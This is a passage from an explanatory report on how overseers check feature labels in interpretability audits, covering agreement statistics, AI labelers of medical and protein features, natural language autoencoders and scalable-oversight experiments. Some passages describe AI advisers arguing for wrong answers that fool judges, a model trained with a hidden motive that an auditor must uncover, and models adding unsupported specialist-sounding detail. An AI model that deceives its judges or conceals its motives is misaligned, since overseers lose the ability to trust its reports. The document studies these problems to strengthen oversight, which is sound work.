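| Share of features that are spurious | Share each labeler flags | Chance agreement | Kappa |
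|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 13% | 20% | 68% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 14% | 76% | 0.25 |

The share in the middle row is close to the one crowd workers found among ImageNet features. In the bottom row, most flags are false alarms, and the two labelers rarely raise the same one. The low kappa correctly reflects that flags are less reliable there, but it does not mean the labelers have become worse. An overseer who compares kappas from two audits therefore needs to know how common each verdict was.

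Other scores have the same problem. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a program that always answered "active" would get an F1 score of 0.67 if half the examples were active, but only 0.26 if 15% were. This is one reason they give for not comparing their scores directly with the much higher scores in an earlier paper.

Cohen's kappa only works for two labelers, but Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha divides the disagreement among the labelers by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. It can handle any number of labelers, more than two kinds of verdict, and missing labels. It can also treat two close ratings on a scale as a smaller disagreement than two opposite ones.

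### A language model and three psychologists

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, compared a language model's verdicts with those of specialists on an unusually large number of features. They were looking for features in another language model that controlled how strongly it expressed the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They first selected features that were active on descriptions of behaviour showing a trait but not on matching descriptions of the opposite behaviour. For extraversion, these were descriptions of extraverted and introverted behaviour.

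They then steered the model with each candidate by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations at several strengths, positive and negative. At each strength, they collected the model's answers to questions such as how it would behave at a social gathering. A judge decided whether the answers stayed coherent and clearly shifted along the trait as expected.

This second step was necessary because a feature could be active on the right text and still have no effect on the answers. One conscientiousness feature was active on 88% of the high-conscientiousness examples and 10% of the low ones, yet steering with it hardly changed the answers. An extraversion feature showed a smaller contrast between high and low examples, but steering with it changed the answers from "kind and respectful" to "full of energy and enthusiasm".

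A language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and a panel of three psychologists each judged the same 723 candidates. The psychologists worked independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The language model kept 286 features, the psychologists kept 138, and both kept 103. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
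|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model kept** | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| **Language model rejected** | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| **Total** | 138 | 585 | 723 |

They agreed on 103 + 402 = 505 features, so kappa works out as follows:

- pₒ = 505/723 ≈ 0.70
- pₑ = (286/723 × 138/723) + (437/723 × 585/723) ≈ 0.56
- κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) ≈ 0.31

Agreement was 70%, only 14 percentage points above the 56% expected by chance. A judge who rejected all 723 features without reading anything would have agreed with the psychologists 81% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.

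Kappa also doesn't show which kind of error the language model made. The model kept 103 of the 138 features that the psychologists kept, a recall of 75%. But it kept 286 features in all, so its precision was 36%. Zhang and colleagues cite the 75% as a sign that language models are useful assistants, and add that human oversight remains essential for precision. That seems fair, since the model could cut a list of 723 features to 286 while losing a quarter of the features the psychologists kept, but would be a poor replacement for them.

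All of this assumes the psychologists' consensus is correct, but a consensus reached by discussion can be wrong. Before the discussion, their Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness, so they had disagreed about a fair number of features. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead people to defer to whoever is most confident.

How large a shift has to be to count as clear is also partly a matter of taste. At one extreme of an openness feature, the model talked about attending exhibitions, and at the other about immersing itself in the beauty of art. The researchers describe this effect as subtle but consistent. Some of the 183 features that only the language model kept may have had real but small effects.

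A few features have better evidence than agreement. Zhang and colleagues chose one feature for each trait and had the steered model fill in a personality questionnaire. In most cases its scores moved in the intended direction.

The judges in this study decided whether steering worked, not whether a model ought to rely on the feature. A feature that makes a model sound more agreeable could pass this test and still be a bad basis for scoring job applicants. The kappa of 0.31 is therefore only indirect evidence about how well a language model would judge whether relying on a feature is legitimate.

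### Higher agreement on everyday features

Agreement can be much higher when the features concern ordinary language. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to use GPT-5-mini to grade the features of their autoencoders, so they checked it against three people with high-school-level English. Each person studied 30 features, reading passages that activated each one, summarizing in a sentence what it responded to, and predicting which of 15 new passages would activate it. One typical feature responded to words for round shapes.

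On average, the model gave the same answer as each person on 97.3% of passages. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on how often the model and the person said yes. It would be about 0.93 if both said yes to a quarter of the passages, and about 0.85 if both said yes to a tenth. In either case, they agreed well above the rate expected by chance.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues had two researchers with experience in interpreting autoencoders rate an AI agent's descriptions of 40 language model features. Each description explained how the text that activated a feature was related to the words the feature promoted, and the researchers rated how plausible it was. With a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as a pass, they agreed on 37 of the 40, with a kappa of 0.826. The sample is so small that two more disagreements would have lowered kappa to about 0.7.

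The same two people also sorted the features into three types: those whose activating text and promoted words shared a meaning, had different but connected meanings, or had no coherent connection. They agreed 70% of the time, as often as the language model and the psychologists did, but their kappa was 0.576 rather than 0.31 because people agree by chance less often with three options. A kappa of 0.576 implies chance agreement of about 29%.

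These studies don't establish that agreement is high on everyday features and low on specialist ones, because they also differ in other ways. Predicting whether a feature will be active on a passage has a definite answer, but judging whether a personality shift is clear is subjective. Both of Liu and colleagues' raters specialized in the same method. None of the studies had raters judge legitimacy.

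Even the 97.3% agreement includes a good deal of shared error. Checked against the actual activations, GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92% of the time for the two kinds of autoencoder that supplied the 30 features. If those features were typical, the model was wrong on about 8% of passages. The people disagreed with it on only 2.7%, so they must have made the same mistake on at least 5%. Independent errors at these rates would have coincided on less than 1% of passages. The errors probably coincided more often because the people and the model had seen the same sort of examples and drawn the same slightly wrong conclusion from them.

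### Agreeing and being wrong

Labelers can agree because they share a misconception. Two laypeople who both reason that sick people have tubes in them will both accept the drain feature in a pneumothorax classifier as intended. They will agree every time on unintended features of this kind and detect none of them. Asking ten more people who reason the same way would raise the overseer's confidence without adding any information.

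Something like this may have happened in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), by Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues. Linguistics students read transcripts of TED talks on 11 subjects and marked which sentences expressed an evaluation. Two students labeled each talk, and an experienced linguist labeled 440 of the sentences as a reference. On entertainment talks, the students' agreement with each other was among the highest of any subject, with a kappa above 0.5. But Krippendorff's alpha for the students and the linguist together was among the lowest.

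Imamovic and colleagues suggest that the students made similar decisions that were wrong by the linguist's standard. The evidence is thin, since the linguist labeled only 40 sentences per subject and the two comparisons use different statistics. The task is also subjective, and the linguist's labels are one person's opinion. Still, an overseer with only the students' labels would have placed the most trust in the labels for some of the subjects where the students differed most from the linguist.

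The reference itself can also be wrong, in which case competent labelers will seem to perform badly. Several large public collections of chest X-rays got their labels from software that reads radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two board-certified radiologists to review such labels for 120 images from each of two collections. Each radiologist agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels overall, and with between 20% and 40% of the labels for pneumothorax.

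When the radiologists disagreed with these labels, the original reports mostly supported the radiologists. Using the labels as an answer key would therefore wrongly make the radiologists look barely competent. In one collection, at least one radiologist disputed the labels of 70 images, and the report agreed with the radiologists in 64 of those cases and with the label in 5. The software often misread negations. It labeled one image as pneumonia although the report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

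The radiologists also disagreed about whether to accept the label on roughly 20% of images, usually because one of them could not see the finding. Rafferty and Rajan chose equal numbers of images for each of six labels, so their figures don't measure the error rate of the collections as a whole. The figures are still a good reason for an overseer to find out where reference labels came from before using them to grade a labeler.

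### Combining several verdicts

With several labelers, the simplest approach is to follow the majority. If three labelers each catch a share p of the spurious features and make their errors independently, the majority catches

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers cases where all three labelers flag the feature, and the second covers cases where exactly two do. If p is 75%, the majority catches 84%. If p is 40%, the majority catches only 35%, which is less than a single labeler would. Adding labelers strengthens both effects. With five, the majority catches 90% when p is 75% and 32% when p is 40%. Voting therefore helps only when each labeler is right more than half the time.

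A labeler's average accuracy can hide the fact that they are right more than half the time on some kinds of cases and less than half the time on others. Suppose each of three laypeople catches 95% of the cues that everyday knowledge reveals, but only 40% of those that require medical knowledge. Majority voting would raise the first figure to 99% and lower the second to 35%. An overseer who looked only at the average might not notice that voting had reduced accuracy on the features that were already hardest for the labelers.

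When labelers' errors are correlated, the labelers agree more often but voting helps less. For example, if three labelers each catch 75% of spurious features and their errors are independent, the majority catches about 84%, and any two labelers agree on 62.5% of the spurious features. If they instead give the same verdict for a shared reason half of the time and judge independently otherwise, the majority catches about 80%, and any two agree on about 81%.

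Real panels can do worse than their best member, as the four pathologists who judged reactive stroma did.

The overseer can also change the voting rule. If one flag out of three is enough to reject a feature, three independent labelers with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity catch 98% of the spurious features but keep only 73% of the intended ones. This rule makes sense if keeping a spurious feature would be much worse than rejecting an intended one.

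### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Majority voting gives every labeler the same weight, even if some are much better than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each labeler's accuracy from the verdicts alone. Their model assumes that every feature has a true status, spurious or intended, which nobody observes directly. Let π be the share of features that are spurious, and let labeler 1 have sensitivity s₁ and specificity t₁, and so on for the others. The probability that labelers 1 and 2 flag a feature and labeler 3 passes it is then

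π s₁s₂(1 − s₃) + (1 − π)(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)t₃

The first term is for a spurious feature and the second for an intended one. The method searches for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each feature as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each labeler's sensitivity and specificity against these provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability that each feature is spurious, giving more weight to the labelers who now appear more accurate.
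4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Weighing labels by each labeler's accuracy can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be spurious or intended, and a labeler with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags it as spurious. The odds that it is spurious are then 9 to 1. If two labelers with 60% sensitivity and specificity pass it, each pass multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.6, reducing them to 4 to 1. A majority vote would keep the feature even though it is 80% likely to be spurious.

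The method needs at least three labelers. Three labelers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and π. Two labelers give only three numbers for five unknowns. The table of 723 features has two labelers, the language model and the psychologists' consensus, so the method cannot determine from it which was more accurate.

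It also makes two strong assumptions: that labelers' errors are independent once the feature's true status is known, and that each labeler is equally accurate on all features of the same status, so that a layperson is as likely to catch a drain as a misplaced text tag. The overseer must also assume that the labelers are mostly right, because the model would fit the verdicts equally well if someone swapped "spurious" and "intended" throughout and reversed every labeler's error rates.

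The most damaging violation of the first assumption is a misconception that labelers share. Suppose three laypeople approve every feature that responds to a medical device, and a radiologist flags several of them. The best-fitting explanation will probably be that the laypeople are accurate and the radiologist raises false alarms. The method would then give the radiologist's flags less weight, even though they were the only correct verdicts on those features.

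An overseer can reduce this risk by mixing in some features whose status is already known, such as ones that respond to a planted cue. The overseer can use these to measure each labeler's accuracy, at least on cues of that kind. The overseer can also recruit labelers who are likely to make different mistakes. A radiologist and a person who knows how the hospital collected its images would probably be more useful together than two radiologists. Two language models trained on much the same text may share many misconceptions, so their agreement may add little evidence.

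### What labeling errors do to an audit

Error rates that seem small can leave many spurious features in a model. In the audit of the classifier for professors and nurses, the researchers switched off 55 of 67 features. Suppose that all their verdicts were correct, so that 55 features were spurious and 12 were intended, and that other labelers then went through the same list:

| Labelers | Spurious features left in | Intended features removed |
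|---|---|---|
| One labeler, 75% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 14 | 1 |
| Majority of three such labelers, independent errors | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| Majority of three such labelers, same verdict for a shared reason half the time | 11 | 1 |
| One labeler, 40% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 33 | 1 |
| Majority of three such labelers, independent errors | 36 | fewer than 1 |
| One labeler with the language model's error rates from the personality study | 17 | 3 |

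The last row counts a feature as spurious if the psychologists rejected it, which gives the language model a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 75%. The model was answering a different question there, so the row is only an illustration.

The labeler in the first row would keep about 25 features, 14 of them spurious. The damage would depend on which spurious features remained, since some have much larger effects than others. Retraining the last layer could then bring some of the gender bias back.

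The labeler's flags would be far more reliable than their passes, because most of the features on the list were spurious. They would flag about 42 features, and 41 of those would be spurious. If the same labeler instead judged the 5,000 ImageNet features, of which 630 were spurious, they would flag about 910, and nearly half of those flags would be wrong. Of the features they passed, only about 4% would be spurious.

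An overseer with limited time for second opinions should therefore recheck the passes on a short list of features chosen because the classifier already seems biased, and the flags on a long list of mostly sound features.

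## AI models as labelers of specialist features

More labelers do not help if none of them knows the domain. Specialists are expensive and an autoencoder can have thousands of features, so an overseer may turn to an AI model that has read far more about medicine than they have. But an overseer who needs the model's expertise will have trouble checking its labels.

### How automatic labelling works

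Many interpretability projects label features as Bouzid and colleagues did for their radiology report model: a language model describes each feature from examples, then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new inputs. The usual score for those predictions is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted activations that were correct, and recall is the share of actual activations that were predicted. A label vague enough to fit every input would score 0.67 on a test where half the inputs activate the feature. Just over half of the radiology model's features had labels that scored between 0.5 and 0.75, so many of those labels may be uninformative. Vague labels also recurred. One, about comparing current images with earlier ones, appeared on 17 features and scored 0.50.

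A high score is good evidence about what a feature detects, because it means the description lets a reader predict when the feature will be active. But it cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the test inputs. Suppose every pneumothorax patient in a collection has a chest drain and nobody else does. If a feature detects drains perfectly, the labels "chest drain" and "pneumothorax" would both score 1, and an overseer who received the second label would approve the feature. To expose the mistake, the test would need X-rays that show one without the other, and somebody would have to know to include them.

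The score is no evidence about legitimacy, because nothing in the calculation refers to the model's task.

A label can also predict when a feature is active without predicting what the feature does. Bouzid and colleagues tested this by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote reports, then having a language model judge how the reports had changed. Unrelated changes were more common than the expected ones. For example, the label "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" had an F1 score of 0.86, but strengthening that feature hardly ever produced the expected change and changed other things in more than half of the reports. One report that had ruled out a pneumothorax now described one.

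Strengthening a feature at every word is a crude intervention, and side effects like these may reveal little about the feature's normal role. Still, a radiologist might notice that a new pneumothorax is the kind of finding doctors report by phone immediately. The feature could be tracking urgency, with phone calls as the most visible sign of it in the text. A layperson reading the label would have no reason to consider this possibility.

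### Claude as auditor of a pneumothorax classifier

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported the experiment that comes closest to a real audit by an AI labeler. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. The drain predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could fit the training labels equally well by detecting the disease or its treatment.

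The classifier was a single linear layer on top of an existing network for radiology images. The team trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on that network's output and shortlisted the 120 features that best separated the X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model that can also read images, then judged each feature from the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active region highlighted. It wrote a short description and gave a score from 0 to 10. It received no drain labels or statistics about the feature.

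The team ran the audit twice, with different instructions:

| | Narrow "tube" prompt | General "spurious" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the training data links drains to pneumothorax | Yes | No |
| Examples of spurious cues | Drains, tubes, catheters, wires, ECG electrodes, surgical clips, pacemakers, image borders, burned-in text, positioning | Medical devices or hardware, image borders, burned-in text, positioning, findings that merely tend to occur alongside the disease |
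| Examples of genuine evidence | The edge of the lung, missing lung markings, a collapsed lung | Much the same list |
| Score used | How specifically the feature marks a tube, drain, catheter or line | How clearly the feature is a spurious cue |
| Features scoring 8 or more that the team kept | 24 | 38 |

Given the general prompt, Claude flagged several kinds of cue besides tubes, including "ECG electrode leads/snaps near the shoulders and upper chest" and "bottom image border / black padding strip edge".

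The two lists shared 18 features. Claude identified another six as tubes under the narrow prompt but did not score them as clearly spurious under the general one, even though a tube is a medical device and the general prompt lists devices as spurious. Claude may have seen tubes that were not there because the narrow prompt led it to expect them, or it may have missed real ones without that hint. It may also have given some of the six features a 7 under the general prompt. There is no way to tell without a specialist's verdict on them.

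The team then used the flagged features to change how the classifier learned. They ranked 600 other X-rays by how strongly the flagged features responded to them, separately for patients with and without pneumothorax. Comparing the network's activations for the top 40% and the bottom 40% of each group gave them a direction that stood for the flagged cues, and they added up to several more directions to capture how those cues vary. Finally, they retrained the linear layer with a penalty:

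loss = classification loss + λ × (average squared influence of the flagged directions on the answer)

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data, in which the drain no longer predicted the disease. Several versions of the penalty guided by Claude's verdicts matched or exceeded 56.0%, and the narrow and general prompts did about equally well.

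This result is encouraging because Claude's verdicts worked about as well as a training set balanced by drain. It also suggests that Claude identified the drain features correctly as a group. The team had separately calculated a drain direction from drain labels, and the eight directions derived from Claude's verdicts captured almost all of it (0.98, where 1 is complete).

The accuracy figures call for some caution because each of the four test groups had only 25 patients. In any one run, a single patient changed a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Even a classifier that matched balanced training would be of little use to a hospital, because 56% accuracy is not much better than the 50% that guessing would average.

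The experiment also relied on drain labels more than an overseer who did not know the cue could. The team computed the directions without drain labels, but had chosen the 600 X-rays so that half of the patients with pneumothorax had no drain and half of the others had one. In the original training set, every pneumothorax patient had a drain, so a comparison within that group would have provided much less information. The team also used drain labels to choose the number of directions and the other settings, by checking worst-group accuracy on 100 further patients. An ordinary hospital archive would contain some mixture of cases, so the method might work without such labels, but this experiment did not test that.

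### How much of the expertise was in the prompt?

The general prompt, unlike the other one, never mentions drains. But it includes two facts that a layperson looking at the drain feature lacks, which are that medical devices are spurious evidence and that the edge of the lung is genuine evidence. Because the prompt already contained most of the judgements about what counts as legitimate evidence, Claude mainly had to recognise whether a highlighted structure was a device, a border, text or part of the lung.

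People without medical training can recognize tubes fairly well, as Cheplygina and colleagues' annotators showed. Telling a lung edge from a skin fold is much harder. Claude also had to attempt this kind of distinction, but Fel and colleagues don't mention a radiologist reviewing its labels. The classifier's accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether the labels were right. If Claude had flagged many lung-edge features, the penalty would probably have suppressed real evidence and lowered the accuracy. But if it had passed a few skin-fold features as lung edges, the accuracy might not have changed, because the test groups differed only in disease and drains.

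The prompt also limited what Claude could catch. Claude was told that ordinary anatomy, such as ribs and spine, is unlikely to be a shortcut and should score near the middle unless the feature clearly tracked something extraneous. Claude could easily mistake a feature that responded to low bone density, and so to a patient's age, for ordinary anatomy. The biased pneumonia model that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians used this cue.

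Claude may still have known the facts in the prompt, which are in any radiology textbook, and a current model could very likely have written the list itself. An overseer could ask for the list and have a radiologist check that single page of criteria instead of 120 features. That would be a good use of an expensive specialist, although an error in the criteria would affect every verdict.

Two further experiments would help separate Claude's contribution from the author's. In one, Claude would judge the same 120 features given only the name of the disease. In the other, laypeople would get the full prompt and the same images. If the laypeople did as well as Claude, Claude's main contribution would have been to save labour.

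### Who checked the labels

Studies of specialist features differ greatly in how they check an AI model's labels. Zhang and colleagues had psychologists and a language model judge the same personality features, and the model kept more than twice as many as the psychologists did. Most studies in medicine and biology have no such comparison.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* used the same model to label features and to check the labels. MedGemma, a model trained on medical text and images, described 100 features from each of two networks that process CT and MRI scans. The researchers had picked the features whose top-activating examples were most consistent in the organs they showed. They then gave a separate run of MedGemma the same images with five candidate descriptions for each feature. It picked the right description for 83 features from one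 network and 70 from the other, compared with 20 expected from guessing.

That is well above chance, but the test was easy. The wrong candidates were descriptions of other features chosen at random, so the judge may often have been choosing between something like an abdomen and a knee. The judge saw no new images, and it probably shared any misconception behind the description. The scans also showed no disease, so no label had to capture the kind of distinction a pneumothorax audit depends on. The study identifies expert evaluation as a key next step.

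Public databases can sometimes replace an expert. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and biologists have recorded what many positions in these chains do. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used such records to check feature labels for a model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The first test needed no label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw five stretches of protein, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick the one that did not. It was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that used only which amino acids the feature had highlighted was right in 36.3%. Of the 17 features that passed the test with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. Claude's success therefore required little knowledge of biology, perhaps partly because Claude was prompted to start from the kind of amino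 acid.

Jedryszek and Crook then had the same language model describe each of the 17 features, and turned the descriptions into predictions. A feature described as "fires on zinc-coordination residues", for instance, should be active at recorded zinc-binding sites more often than at other amino acids of the same kind. Every claim about the kind of amino acid was correct. Claims about its setting or function, which take more biological knowledge, held up in 11 of the 16 cases they could test.

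The language model's claims about the setting in which a feature is active held up in 9 of 10 cases for features active only in particular settings, but in only 2 of 6 for features that responded to one kind of amino acid almost everywhere. The model seems to have added specialist-sounding detail to features that had a simpler explanation. The numbers are small, and some claims may have failed only because there was too little data to confirm them. But this kind of error matters because a non-expert overseer could easily take the extra detail as a sign of expertise.

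An overseer can use a database check without recognising anything in the protein, but someone still has to match each description to the right category in the database, which Jedryszek and Crook did by hand. For X-rays, the nearest equivalent to the database would be a collection with reliable labels for drains, skin folds and the other candidate cues.

In pathology, explanations of a classifier can be checked against specialists' written knowledge. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) starts with 989 terms for things visible in tissue, extracted from the captions of educational pathology videos, rather than with features from a sparse autoencoder. The method expresses what a classifier detects in a slide as a combination of a few of these terms, and a language model turns the most influential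 ones into a short explanation. Another language model then compares the explanation with a reference text that a pathologist curated from the literature.

The explanations had an average F1 score of 0.50 across 11 disease classes, compared with 0.09 for explanations built from random terms. Scores ranged from 0.38 for a bile duct cancer to 0.69 for one type of kidney cancer. A pathologist also reviewed some of the explanations claim by claim, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.87 with the language model's. This is much stronger evidence for the language model's scores than a model's agreement with itself.

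However, the reference text describes how the disease should look, not what the classifier relies on. If a classifier had learned to recognise one hospital's staining, an accurate explanation would score badly. The method would also struggle to produce one, since its vocabulary consists of terms for tissue. A high score is good evidence that a classifier uses at least some recognised signs of the disease, but a low score could mean that the explanation is bad, or that the classifier relies on a spurious cue or on valid evidence that pathologists have not yet described.

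The alternative is to take the labels directly from specialists. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026), three pathologists had outlined tissue patterns on each of 1,015 prostate tissue samples. The researchers used most of these outlines to adjust an autoencoder so that certain features matched the patterns, which gave names to 69 of its 2,048 features. On tissue samples not used in training, the named features detected the most aggressive grade of cancer with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on which of up to six pathologists supplied the reference labels.

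These labels are more trustworthy than the others, but they cover only what the pathologists had outlined. The grading network also uses the other 1,979 features. When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the features named for a given grade, the network lost 49% to 98% of its predictions of that grade. At the lower end, about half of the predictions remained, based on other features. Those features could include a spurious cue, which examining the named features would not reveal.

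### Turning activity directly into text

Automatic labelling describes an autoencoder's features one at a time, so the overseer has to work out what a combination of them means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that describes a language model's whole activation vector at one point in a text.

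It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the vector. Training pushes both to reduce

‖h − reconstruction‖²

so the text has to carry as much information about the vector as possible. The copies first learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote, and at that stage the text recovers about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. After full training it recovers 60% to 80%.

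The method can reveal a cue that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The model seemed to have inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Finding these examples confirmed the explanation.

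But the explanations contain false statements. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a rhyming couplet, but the prompt did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model compare such claims with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

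These rules of thumb would be less useful in a specialist audit. An explanation might give the theme as "a thin line near the edge of the chest", but the verdict depends on whether the line is a lung edge or a skin fold, and explanations are least reliable about such details. A reader can also catch an invented quotation by searching the prompt, but checking a claim about an X-ray against the image requires being able to read X-rays. The published tests were on language models, so it is unknown how often the method would make such mistakes about medical images.

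Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are most concerned that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that go beyond what the activation contains, because it is a full language model with its own knowledge of the world. If it found a chest drain in a medical model's activations, it might reasonably infer a pneumothorax and report it. The overseer would then read that the medical model had detected the disease rather than just the treatment.

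Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), recommends confirming findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. It also describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had the explanations but not the training data that had implanted the motive. Without the explanations, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

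Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work with nearer-term uses. This work includes tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already builds monitors on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

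An overseer can reasonably treat such a text, or an automatic label, as a lead. If it mentions a tube, they can find patients with and without tubes and compare the model's answers. If it names a subtle sign of disease, they could have a second AI model challenge the claim, but they would then have to judge an argument about a subject they do not know.

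## Debate, critique and other help for non-expert judges

Judging an argument about an unfamiliar subject is an instance of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Researchers have tried giving the supervisor an AI adviser, a debate between two AI models, or an AI-written critique. No one appears to have tested debate or critique on verdicts about a model's features, so applying this research to feature audits is an inference.

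### Scoring non-experts against experts

Researchers can only tell whether help works if someone knows the right answers. In a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts try to get reliable work out of an AI model that knows more than they do but does not always give its best answer. They cannot consult experts, who only score the result at the end. The model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts, hence the name. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the design with people who lack software expertise and judges a method by the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision.

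In an early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had people answer multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, with and without a language model to talk to. They scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, whose own best score was 66%. The published estimate for experts was 90%. The results come from only four people, who saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not.

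But a later reanalysis, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer these questions correctly. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy would not help a layperson tell a lung edge from a skin fold, because they would have to accept the model's answer every time.

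An overseer could also search the web, but this has limits. Specialists wrote GPQA, a test of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to be hard to answer by searching. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34% after spending more than 30 minutes on average, when guessing would give 25%. Experts in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes GPQA's creators as hoping that such difficult questions would make realistic oversight experiments possible.

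### A single adviser

In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. Researchers usually make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. This imitates a bad case of ordinary AI training, in which a model learns to give answers people approve of, whether or not they are true.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested consultancy with questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The advisers, most of them from a university debating team, had the full story and could show the judge short verified quotes. Judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, but advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

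The judges were also too confident. The researchers scored each verdict as

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who answered 50–50 immediately would score −1. The average with a human adviser was −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of that. Confident mistakes had cancelled out the benefit of being right three quarters of the time.

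When an AI model labels a feature for an overseer, it acts as a single adviser that has chosen its own answer and may usually be right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied this arrangement with weaker AI models as judges. The adviser convinced the judges equally often whether the answer it chose was right or wrong.

### Two opposed debaters

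In a debate, two equally capable AI models argue for different answers, and the judge reads both sides before choosing. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a debater who hides evidence or makes a false claim risks being caught by the other debater.

When Michael and colleagues used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with a single adviser (consultancy), and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage (78%, against 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 quoted less evidence than people did and was much worse at defending a wrong answer.

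*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. In further tests with AI judges, selecting for more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where advisers defending wrong answers gained the most from this selection.

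These judges lacked only the text of the story. Once a debater quoted the relevant sentence, the judge could understand it, and software confirmed that it came from the text. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with such verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a consistent but false account.

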